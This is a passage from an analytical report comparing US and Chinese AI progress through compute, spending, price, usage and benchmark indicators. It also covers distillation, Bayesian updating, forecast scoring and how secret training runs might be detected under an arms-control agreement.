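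No one seems to have run a test like Martinez's on national AI figures. Checks do exist for single companies. The LMSYS experiment supported DeepSeek's account of its serving costs, and OpenAI's cloud bill roughly matched the power capacity it disclosed. A national test could compare the AI capacity that each Chinese province reports with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, to see whether the gap is larger where officials have more to gain from a high number. Researchers could test US states' announcements of new data centres in the same way.

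Such a test would be harder than one using night lights. Cooling equipment looks much the same whether a building runs AI chips or ordinary servers, and new chips do more work for the same power, so a province could truthfully report capacity growing much faster than its cooling.

We can't just cut China's AI figures by Martinez's 35%. Governments nearly always want economic growth to look higher, but export controls give China reasons to hide some of its computing capacity. An official count of its AI chips could be too high because provinces exaggerate, or too low because it leaves out smuggled chips.

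## Combining the indicators into an estimate

Official chip counts and most of the other figures can be too high or too low, so analysts need several indicators. The table shows the latest comparisons. The capex and power rows use Moody's and IEA figures reported by Caixin Global. The price row compares Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, using data from Taboga and Artificial Analysis. The last row gives the benchmark estimate for reference.

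| Indicator | Latest comparison | Target | Delay | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | US 4–6 times China (2026 forecasts) | Computing capacity | Up to a year or more ahead of models | Memory prices, ByteDance's unpublished spending |
| AI computing power received since 2022 | US about 7 times China | Computing capacity | Months ahead of models | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
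| Data-centre power | US 1.9 times China (end of 2025) | Upper limit on computing capacity | Months or years ahead of models | Sites that don't run AI chips |
| Chip rents | No comparable pair of prices | Scarcity of computing capacity | Almost none | Export controls split the market |
| API price | US 2 times China per output token, 1.1–1.4 times per task (July 2026) | Diffusion | None | Profit margins, tokens used per task |
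| Company token counts | Google and ByteDance about equal (October 2025) | Diffusion | Weeks or months | Different definitions, agents |
| OpenRouter tokens, ten most-used models | China 6 times US (early December 2026) | Diffusion among developers | Days | Cached text, missing customers |
| Revenue from models | US about 10 times China (2026) | Diffusion that people pay for | Months | Access to markets, open weights |
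| Benchmarks | US about 5 months ahead, range 4–8 (mid-2026) | Frontier capability | None for released models | Tuning for tests, unreleased models |

Most of the conflicts in the table arise because the indicators measure different things. China can lead the US sixfold in tokens on OpenRouter and trail it tenfold in revenue because customers pay far more per token for US models and OpenRouter is a small part of the market. The US lead is much smaller in data-centre power than in AI computing because most Chinese data centres do work other than AI.

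One conflict remains. Computing capacity is supposed to produce frontier capability, but the United States has several times as much capacity and is only months ahead.

### How a tenfold gap becomes a few months

The gap in computing between some individual developers is even wider than the national gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

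Suppose that capability depended only on computing power. A follower's lag would then be

lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the leader's computing).

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 20 months. That is much longer than any estimate of the lag for 2026.

Methods also improve. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If developers in both countries use the same methods, the leader's effective computing grows about 11-fold a year (4 × 2.8), and the same tenfold gap amounts to a lag of only 11 months. To shorten the lag to eight months, the follower would have to cut the computing it needs by a further factor of two, and to shorten it to five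 months, by a factor of about 3.6. This calculation is rough and uses growth rates from before 2026, but it indicates how large a saving the other explanations must account for.

*Published methods.* The assumption that everyone uses much the same methods is fairly realistic. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Chinese developers contribute methods too. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Z.ai and others had adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing and memory needed to handle long texts.

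US laboratories can use DeepSeek's techniques too, though. Some methods also save more computing at larger scale, which favours whoever has more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in computing. The calculation supports this, because the follower is still 11 months behind when both sides use equal methods.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, mostly helps the follower. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a much smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. The smallest Qwen model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how far a stronger model's ability can be compressed. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pre-training computing on a graduate-level science test and at least a hundred times on a mathematics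 test. This gap suggests that distillation is best at transferring narrow skills.

Distillation saves less across many skills. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so a factor of six is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation overall narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, which is about the saving the calculation needs.

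How much Chinese developers really gained is harder to say. Of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, over 13 million went to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150–400 billion tokens, at least seven times as much as Olmo 3 used in the stage where a model learns from example answers. That is enough to matter. DeepSeek's share is not, and yet its V4 Pro came within about eight months of the US frontier by CAISI's measure. (Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own models, so DeepSeek may have used others.)

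Distillation may also be losing importance. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and another model's answers can't replace its own attempts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise thinks Chinese progress would not slow much if Chinese labs lost access to US models.

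US officials disagree. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data but much weaker evidence of how far the data improved their models, and the technical writers have the better case on that question.

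*Serving users.* A third explanation is that US companies need much of their computing for customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller than the gap in spending. This explains little in Anthropic's case, because serving customers took only about 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. If a Chinese rival had a tenth of Anthropic's computing and served nobody, Anthropic would still have more than seven times as much for research and training. OpenAI probably uses a larger share for serving because of ChatGPT's free users, but Epoch AI finds that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

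The explanation works better for national totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. But this narrows the gap between the two countries only if China devotes a larger share of its chips to frontier models than the United States does.

In theory, shared methods and a several-fold saving from distillation are enough to reconcile the two gaps. Smuggled chips and rented foreign ones also help, because they make the true gap in computing smaller than the recorded one. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow when the US lead in spending grows or when US developers stop selling their best models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

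### Updating without counting evidence twice

An analyst who believes that each indicator is weak evidence still has to decide how far to move when several point the same way. The standard tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio, where odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability).

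An analyst might start by giving a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, to the claim that a rival's best model is within three months of the frontier. An outside laboratory then tests the rival's new model and gets a strong result. The analyst thinks such a result has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The next day competitors' shares fall, which the analyst thinks has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, giving a ratio of 1.2.

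If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the probability is 37.5%. But if traders sold only because they had read the test result, the fall in share prices adds no information, so its ratio is 1 and the probability is 33%. In general, the second ratio has to be calculated assuming the first piece of evidence is already known.

The four-percentage-point error grows quickly if the analyst counts repeated reports as independent evidence. Ten news stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 61% if they were independent. If all ten repeat one leak, as many of the articles on ByteDance's $70 billion plan did, the estimate should rise only to 23%. The technical case against distillation also has fewer independent sources than it seems to, because Nathan Lambert wrote both the Interconnects article and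 the later one.

A commercial indicator often has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it would look much the same whether the hypothesis were true or false. For example, cheap Chinese models would gain share on OpenRouter whether they were three months behind or eight. A good direct test can outweigh several such indicators. If a government laboratory then ran private tests and found the rival well behind, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, the analyst's estimate would drop from 37.5% to 13%.

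The ratios are judgements, since there are too few past cases to measure them, so other values are worth trying. If the ratio for the first test were 1.5 instead of 2, the probability after two independent items would be 31%.

### Models that are not for sale

Commercial indicators don't reflect a model that nobody can buy. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The model therefore had no share of OpenRouter's traffic, and outsiders could not have estimated its ability from Anthropic's revenue.

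CAISI did test it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its scores beside those of models on general sale:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model on general sale | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser's software) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Including the withheld model nearly doubles the US lead on ExploitBench, from 19 points to 36, but hardly changes it on PortBench. So we can't correct for withheld models by adding a fixed number of months.

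China has had at least one much milder case. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, outsiders would lose the open weights that make Chinese capability easier to check than American capability.

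Military programmes are a bigger blind spot. A classified model has no public price or token count, and the payments for it may be unlabelled in a contractor's accounts. Its data centre would still need chips and power, but satellite images would not show what the chips were used for. The House committee put part of its evidence in a classified annex.

New methods can also raise capability with little new spending. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. One stage of R1's training used $294,000 of computing, far too little to show up in China's capex.

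### Who combines the figures

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, comes closest to routinely combining indicators of national AI capability. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to assess the capabilities and adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. Its reports give separate findings on capability, cost and adoption, with no combined score.

Separating capability from adoption is useful. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. But a month later people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, so a ranking by adoption would have placed it far too low.

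CAISI takes its adoption data from the same public sources as everyone else. In September 2025 it reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. It also counted 97.5 million requests to DeepSeek V3.1 on OpenRouter in four weeks, about 25% more than for a comparable US open-weight model, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also compares the cost of running two models on tasks that both solve. By that measure, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a similar US model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

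CAISI has an interest in the answer because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. When CAISI published its 2025 results, the commerce secretary said they showed that American AI "dominates". But CAISI fixed its list of tests for V4 Pro in advance and included some that developers can't train for. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind, rather than the eight months CAISI estimated.

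Congressional bodies combine evidence more loosely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that adoption in China feeds further progress, citing prices and the more than 100,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen. The House Committee on Homeland Security collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and held classified briefings. These sources gave it evidence on private use that OpenRouter can't supply.

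The committee's conclusion about capability is less convincing. It argued that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as hacking. Its main example was a US developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The report came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and more than six after Anthropic's staff first had a version. The gap in that skill may be shorter than people assumed, but this example suggests a gap close to six months. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average.

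Epoch AI combines the widest range of figures, including chip sales, company accounts, power and benchmarks. It guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the computing gap has too. That is plausible, but two roughly flat trends can't show that one causes the other.

### Scoring past estimates

Few of these estimates can be scored for accuracy. In April 2025 the House committee on China said the US lead was probably closer to three months than to the often-quoted 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In Epoch AI's data the lead never fell below four months. By that standard the committee's estimate was too low, though much closer than the 18-month figure it criticised.

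Forecasts of spending and use have also been wrong. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan cited plans by the four largest US spenders to invest $650 billion that year. By the autumn, those companies' forecasts were 11–14% higher, partly because of memory prices. The OpenRouter study suggested that open-weight models had settled at about 30% of tokens, but this proved wrong within a year.

scaling01's forecast is still open. The central estimates for China matching Mythos Preview run from late December 2026 to early March 2027. Z.ai seems to have got there sooner in building attacks, but the forecast was about general capability.

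A forecast that others can score needs a measure, a date and a probability. For example, an analyst might give a 40% chance that a Chinese model will reach 160 on Epoch AI's index by the end of March 2027. The usual score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and this analyst would get 0.36 if the model reached 160 in time and 0.16 if it didn't. Scores over many forecasts would show which analysts' likelihood ratios are reliable.

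### Using the same figures to verify an agreement

Governments might one day use financial and energy data to check whether a country is keeping an agreement to limit AI. In 2024, Akash Wasil and co-authors reviewed ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and undeclared data centres. Financial intelligence and energy monitoring need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, as do satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers. Other methods require inspections or special rules for chips.

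Detecting secret data centres is easier in one way than estimating capability, because an inspector needs to know only whether a large site exists, not how good its models are. A secret one-gigawatt data centre would need about $30 billion of computing hardware and as much electricity as a city. But energy monitoring alone would probably miss a smaller site. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $250 million and draw about 18 megawatts, as an ordinary factory might. Running at 40% of their top speed for four months, they could perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's guess for the number used to train o1.

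In 2025, Mauricio Baker and co-authors proposed a more direct approach with six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers could check what chips are doing as well as where they are. But they need the cooperation of the country under inspection, and developers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

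Estimation is harder when the observed party has a reason to hide. For the claim that starts at 20%, suppose the rival has announced nothing. If a company with such a model would announce it 90% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and cuts the probability to about 2%. If the company would hide the model 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls only to 15%, so silence provides very little reassurance.

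A party hiding something also knows which figures others watch. It can generate its own power, buy chips through shell companies, or put a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre. Suppose that energy data, financial records and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret site. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. If the training run is inside a declared data centre, however, the electricity use and chip purchases have an innocent explanation, which leaves only the 40% chance that a whistleblower exposes it.
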